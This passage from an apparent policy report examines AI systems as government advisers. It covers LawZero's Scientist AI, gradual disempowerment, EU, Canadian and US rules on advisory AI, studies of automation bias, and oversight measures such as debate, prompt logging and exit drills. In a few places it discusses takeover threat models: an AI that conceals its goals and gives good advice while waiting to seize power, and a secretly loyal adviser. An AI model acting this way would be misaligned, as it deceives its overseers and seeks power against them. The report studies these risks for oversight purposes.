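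One proposal is that, if several forecasts would each come true, the predictor should choose by a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the least certain forecast. In the bank example that would presumably be 60 per cent, because it is closer to an even chance. The predictor would then have made the withdrawals six times as likely as under the other forecast, without aiming to harm the bank. A person would need to look at both forecasts and make a policy decision about which to publish.

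### Objections to the disinterested predictor

Carlsmith's report, which predates LawZero's proposal, gives a reason to doubt that careful training can keep a system free of goals. If planning helps with prediction, a system trained hard enough to predict may start to plan, even if its developers didn't intend it. LawZero replies that Scientist AI would have to state its causal reasoning in a form people can inspect, which should make a hidden goal easier to find.

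Carlsmith's later essay offers some support for LawZero. Power-seeking of the usual kind requires planning to change the world over several years, which is different from planning how to answer one question. He thinks people could probably get a great deal of useful intellectual work from systems that don't do this long-term planning. Whether very accurate prediction leads to long-term planning is an empirical question, and nobody has yet built a highly capable version of Scientist AI to test it on.

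Critics also doubt that a system can learn what causes what if it never acts. Data may show that towns with more police have more crime, but this could be because people report more crime when police are nearby, or because towns with more crime hire more police. A scientist might run an experiment to find out. Scientist AI would not seek one out, and if two theories fitted past observations equally well, it would average their predictions. It could still learn from other people's experiments. But if agents that run their own experiments learn faster, companies will have a strong reason to prefer them, and Carlsmith's premise about incentives will remain true.

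An honest answer can also be dangerous. A predictor asked for the most effective way to cure cancer might accurately describe a plan that involves building a powerful AI agent. LawZero would use a second copy of the system to block answers likely to cause serious harm. LawZero would also stop members of the public from asking how agents would behave, so that they couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Ministers constantly ask how voters, companies and other governments will behave, so they would need a version with fewer restrictions.

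The human cases suggest a different limitation, which is that a system with no aims can still gain authority. Kentucky's risk scores had no aims, yet a recommendation based on them changed judges' decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal checks her adviser's recommendations least when the adviser is well informed and shares her interests, so a predictor that everyone correctly trusted would gain more real authority than one they doubted. The predictor would not try to use that authority, but the people who chose its questions could. Cabinet Office officials, for example, partly determined what SAGE studied by setting its questions.

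A disinterested predictor would probably still be a better adviser than a chatbot that learns from approval. The predictor should give two politicians the same answer to the same factual question, whatever they hope to hear, and it would have no reason to flatter people into relying on it.

### Losing control without an opponent

Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI system with hidden aims or secret loyalties. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over people's work, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want, though each step might seem sensible to those who take it. Competition puts any company or country that holds back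 at a disadvantage, and those that benefit from the change can use their wealth to influence the rules.

AI that only gives advice would cause just part of this. A state whose officials followed AI recommendations would still need people to pay taxes and carry out its orders, so they would keep much of their bargaining power. But it might no longer need their judgement. Today, analysts and civil servants can question or slow down a bad policy because ministers depend on them to prepare it. They would lose that influence if a chatbot could prepare it instead.

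An obvious reply is that institutions correct their mistakes. Carlsmith made a similar point four years before Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that a system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm but will not resist when people try to stop it. He therefore found it much harder to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem" before it became a catastrophe.

Some of the cases support him. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits, JPMorgan stopped using proxy advisers for its American votes, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. None of these advisers resisted. But JPMorgan and the Pentagon only exchanged one adviser for another.

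Credit ratings fit Carlsmith's view less well. Congress acted against them only after a financial crisis, 35 years after the SEC had adopted them, and many references to ratings survived. The agencies lobbied and bargained for their own interests, which an AI system without aims would not do, but many of the obstacles to removing the references came from investors and local governments that had grown used to ratings.

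Institutions also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. A financial crisis is hard to miss, but when a judge wrongly detains a defendant, nobody sees that the defendant would have behaved well if released. American cities kept using some letters even though their own trials had found them no better than the old ones. Advice that makes decisions slightly worse in thousands of places may never cause a failure large enough for anyone to investigate.

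The reply therefore depends on how fast institutions take decisions back compared with how fast they hand them over. Suppose that each year an institution gives AI 10 per cent of the decisions people still make and takes back 2 per cent of those AI already makes. AI's share will settle at 10/(10 + 2), or about 83 per cent. If the institution takes back 10 per cent a year, the share will settle at half. Nobody has measured these rates. Kulveit and colleagues in effect worry that institutions will take decisions back more slowly as people lose the skills and bargaining power to do so. The Polish doctors may be an early example of lost skill.

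### Which theories the cases support

The cases best support theories in which the adviser's motives matter little. Ratings and risk scores changed decisions because of rules and fear of blame, and would have done so no matter who or what produced them. This makes the early stages of gradual disempowerment more believable. The cases provide much less evidence about its final stage, because in every case people could still change the arrangement, even if it took an Act of Congress.

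The evidence also gives indirect reasons to worry more about a secretly loyal AI adviser. Officials often can't tell what a chatbot has added to a briefing, and many offices use the same few models, whose answers can be quite similar. A person who controlled one of those models could exploit both facts. But none of the seven cases includes a proven attempt to do so, and Pentagon staff and British departments were able to change suppliers.

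The evidence weakens the idea that an AI adviser could take over an institution simply by arguing better than everyone else. Mayors, city officials and judges ignored a lot of good advice. There is still reason not to dismiss the idea altogether, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than any human they tested, and newer models may be better still. However, most of the effect wore off within months, and an official persuaded by an AI still needs colleagues, money and a routine to carry out the policy.

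The cases provide little evidence about Carlsmith's main concern, a system far more capable than its users that conceals its goals. The human advisers were no more intelligent than the people they advised, and the risk scores were simple formulas. Claude and the government chatbots are much more capable, but researchers have little information about how they affected decisions. A system waiting for a better opportunity to gain power would give good advice in the meantime, so its record would look the same as an honest adviser's.

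## How advisory AI can be overseen

Many rules on automated decisions apply only when a machine makes the decision. A company can try to avoid them by arguing that its system only gives advice, as credit rating agencies did when they told courts that their ratings were only opinions.

### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

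The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low.

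The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of her score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, a company may produce such a score only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

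In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority and disregarded the bank's formal right to decide. The result therefore depends on evidence about how people use the advice. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the same score might be only advice at a bank that uses it differently.

Decisions can match advice that didn't influence them. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score might have refused most of them without the score. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched 70 per cent of the recommendations that he or she had not seen. Advice can also have considerable influence without meeting the standard in OQ's case. The algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city changed many decisions, but judges released more than half of the defendants it recommended detaining, so a court would struggle to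 say that its advice settled "almost all" cases.

The GDPR rule also protects only individuals about whom someone makes a decision, so it would not cover a chatbot that helped a minister choose between two pension policies.

### Advice under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies more on a system's intended use than on evidence about how people use it. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits, policing and assistance to judges. A system intended for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk even if a person makes every decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

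A developer can claim an exemption if the system performs only a minor task, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment. Under the draft, a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant law and internal guidance could qualify. A tool that recommends what to do about a particular claim could not, because the Commission thinks a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role".

The draft also addresses agenda-setting. Software for visa applications may scan documents, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and remain exempt. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by value or labels some as less useful to the officer.

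Another exemption covers systems that improve work a person has already finished, as long as they do not materially change the result. Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must still register the system in an EU database, according to the law firm Steptoe. They cannot exempt a system on the list if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or likely behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

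General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because their legal classification depends on what the developer intends them for. If a company markets a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising encouraged them. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and it planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

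The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not include advising ministers on policy. An AI system built only to help redesign a benefit for the whole country is therefore not high-risk, although one that recommends whether a particular family should receive that benefit is. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act does not mention the opposite problem, in which confident reviewers replace good advice with worse judgements. Angelova and colleagues found this problem in a mid-Atlantic city.

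None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
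| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The duties do not apply to other systems already on the market unless their developers significantly change the design. The amendment did not change the exemption for preparatory tasks or the oversight duty.

Organisations that use AI, including ministries that use chatbots, must already help their staff to understand it. AlgorithmWatch had feared that the amendment would remove this duty from them. The final text keeps a weaker version, under which organisations must help staff develop their understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

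### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, uses a broader test. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of an official making an administrative decision, so a department can't avoid it by showing that the official seldom follows the advice. Before using a system, the department must assess its likely impact and publish the result. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

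In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, so it would not have governed Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

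The American test, like the one in OQ's case, depends on how much the advice contributed to the decision. An agency whose staff also read the file could argue that the file was the principal basis and the AI's recommendation only one factor. That would be hard to disprove without a record of what the staff would have decided alone. Canada's test avoids this argument, but it also covers systems that hardly affect anyone's decisions. It applies only to administrative decisions, so, like the other rules, it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that helps to write policy.

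### Rules made for human advisers

Governments have regulated policy advice from people before. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs committees that advise the president or federal agencies and include members from outside the government. Congress had found that there were too many such committees, and worried that special interests could use them to influence policy out of public view.

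The Act applies to committees and similar groups, so it would not cover a chatbot or even a single human adviser. Influence does not bring an adviser under the Act either. For decades, a committee of the American Bar Association gave the Justice Department its opinion of possible federal judges. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not apply, because the government had neither set up nor controlled the committee. A court applying the same reasoning to SCHUFA would have asked who ran the company and ignored how closely banks followed its scores.

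Several of the Act's requirements could still serve as models for rules on AI advisers:

| Rule for advisory committees | Possible equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| A charter states the committee's purpose and whom it advises | The agency publishes what the system may advise on and who answers for it |
| A federal official approves each agenda and attends each meeting | A named official approves the system's standing instructions |
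| Members represent a fair balance of views | No direct equivalent for one model, but the agency could require a second source of advice |
| The public can attend most meetings | None, since there is no meeting |
| The committee keeps minutes, and the public can inspect its papers | The agency keeps prompts and answers, and releases them later where it can |
| The charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it | Permission to use the system lapses in the same way |

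The rule that advisory committees be balanced is the hardest to apply to AI. A committee can include a trade unionist and an employer, who will object to different things. An agency could tell one model to argue for both sides, but the same training would influence both arguments. Whoever writes the system's instructions can also decide in advance which options it will mention, so a charter that described the system's purpose but not its instructions would leave out much of how the agenda is set.

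Publishing advice has limits even for human advisers, since ministers still departed from SAGE's advice after its minutes became public. It would be more useful for an AI system whose advice officials follow without telling anyone, because outsiders currently cannot see that advice.

### Whether human review works

Most of these rules rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that oversight rules can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use flawed systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

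AlgorithmWatch found that British, German and EU guidance on chatbots calls for human oversight without specifying what the human should do. An official who skims a draft and approves it is still technically "in the loop". Switzerland's centre for AI competence goes a little further by requiring officials to be able to justify any decision they base on a chatbot's results. This tests whether officials have reasons for their decisions, but they could get those reasons from the chatbot too.

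People reviewing AI advice have had mixed results in studies. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore seems most useful for tasks she could already do well without help, so an office has reason to find out which tasks those are.

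Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

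One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. Their 199 participants had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were shown the advice and an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. People also liked the most effective designs least, so an office that chose software by asking its staff might choose a less effective design.

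In a less encouraging study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer, which removes one common objection.

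Being more sceptical of all advice helps only if much of it is bad. Suppose an AI system recommends one of two options in each of 100 cases and is right in 90. If deciding first makes people reject an extra 10 per cent of recommendations, good and bad alike, they will reject nine more right ones and one more wrong one. To improve decisions, the procedure must help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes can, but the radiologists' results do not.

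Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is also useful even if it doesn't improve their decisions. An office can compare their answers before and after the advice to count how often it changed their minds, which an override rate doesn't measure. The record is imperfect because people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

### Delegation: deciding some cases without advice

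An office worried about delegation could go further and withhold the advice in a random sample of cases. The office would learn how its staff decide without it, and the staff would keep some practice. A large enough sample would also serve as the kind of cap on reliance that Oberman proposes.

Withholding advice in randomly chosen cases leads people to make worse decisions in those cases if the advice is good. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year, and its staff make mistakes in 8 per cent of cases with advice and 10 per cent without. Withholding advice in 5 per cent of cases would cause about ten extra mistakes a year. The office would need roughly two years of results to tell the difference from chance, and a smaller office would need longer. It would also have to explain to some applicants that their cases were handled less carefully because of a random draw.

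Dane County's trial shows that a working court can withhold advice at random for two years. There seems to be no evidence that permanently withholding advice in a random sample of cases prevents people from deferring in the rest. The finance experiment with randomly withheld advice suggests that this practice could make confident staff defer more.

An organisation could also limit how far each recommendation moves its decision. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes mixing the AI's recommendation with one from a method the organisation has already tested:

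*action* = *w* × *AI's recommendation* + (1 − *w*) × *tested method's recommendation*.

If the AI recommends putting 60 per cent of a fund into shares and the tested method recommends 40 per cent, a *w* of 0.25 means the organisation invests 45 per cent. The weight *w* rises or falls with evidence of the AI's reliability, and Dixon gives little importance to the AI's stated confidence. This is sensible because the model in AlgorithmWatch's test gave opposite conclusions with the same "medium" confidence.

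In Dixon's simulations, adjusting the weight in this way worked better than five simpler rules, except when the AI was consistently poor. In that case, a rule that quickly fell back on the older, tested method did best. The evidence comes only from simulations and past market data. Adjusting the weight also requires the organisation to keep the older method running, and it suits decisions about amounts rather than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a judge should release a defendant.

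### Agenda-setting: rival advisers and logged prompts

A rival adviser can reveal an option or an argument that the first adviser left out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

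Each question had a right answer, however, and one debater always defended it. A minister can't be sure that either debater is right, and a debate between two options will not reveal a third that both debaters ignore. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so a useful rival adviser may have to be a person, or at least work from different information. Consulting a rival mostly takes more of the decision-maker's time. Johnson's meetings in September 2020 show the risk that a decision-maker will use the disagreement to put off a hard choice.

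Logging prompts lets reviewers check the questions as well as the answers. A reviewer could remove the minister's name and opinions from the prompt behind a briefing, rerun it, and see whether the model still assessed the evidence the same way. Reviewers could also use logs from across a department to find that twenty officials had asked nearly the same question and mistaken similar answers for agreement. AlgorithmWatch argues that reviewers can detect such collective risks only by comparing how different people use AI.

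Reviewing a sample of the logs would take a modest amount of work. At Redbox's peak, checking 1 per cent of messages for ten minutes each would have taken about 50 hours a week. The more serious problem is that officials may ask fewer questions or switch to private accounts if they expect others to read their half-formed ideas. Departments could reduce this risk by delaying publication and letting only a small team see recent logs.

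There is no direct evidence that logging improves decisions. Such evidence would be hard to gather at present, because even the UK's defence ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork. An unread log would do nothing to limit agenda-setting by AI, so a department would need to assign someone to read it.

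### Dependence: exit drills and changes of supplier

In an exit drill, an office works without AI for a fixed period and measures what it can still do. Staff get practice, and managers learn how much they would lose if the system failed.

Airlines have dealt with automation eroding people's skills for longer than governments have. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, out of concern that autopilots were weakening their skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position and noticing that an instrument had failed.

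The study included only sixteen pilots, but its result is worrying for office work, which is nearly all mental. It also suggests that a drill should include the whole task. If an analyst writes a report without AI but works from documents that AI selected the day before, she gets no practice at selecting documents, the skill she is most likely to forget.

Drills reduce output most where AI helps most. In the earlier invented example, analysts completed 100 reports a week with AI and 40 without. Four weeks a year without AI would reduce their output by 240 reports, or nearly 5 per cent of the annual total. That loss may be acceptable for an intelligence agency but too large for an office that could survive a month's delay. No government appears to have published results from a drill of this kind.

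There is better evidence for changing suppliers regularly. The Pentagon replaced Claude, and might have done so faster if a second model had already had security approval. Keeping two approved suppliers costs money and duplicates work, but it limits what either company can demand. It does not protect the skills people need to work without any model.

### Embedding: rules that expire

A rule that cites an AI system's output could lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. At present, such rules continue until somebody makes the effort to remove them. With an expiry date, the people who want to keep a rule would have to make the effort to renew it and explain why. If the SEC's 1975 rule on the use of credit ratings had expired every five years, the SEC would have had to defend it six times before the financial crisis.

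It might well have renewed the rule each time, given how much opposition there was to removing ratings in 2008. The history of advisory committees also suggests that renewal can become a habit. By 1993, their charters had been expiring every two years for two decades unless renewed, yet President Clinton ordered agencies that year to abolish at least a third of the committees that no law required. He would have had little reason to do so if expiry had removed the unnecessary ones.

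Renewal would be a stronger check if it depended on new evidence. An agency that wanted to keep a risk score in its rules could be required to publish what happened in the cases its staff decided without the score. But expiry dates would leave businesses less sure which standard would apply in five years.

The agency would also need to replace the rule with something, as US bank regulators did when they substituted banks' own analysis for credit ratings. If a bank or benefits office no longer had anyone who could do its own analysis, it would probably keep using the AI system's output after the rule expired. Nobody has yet tested expiry dates on rules that cite AI, so the case for them rests on these older examples.
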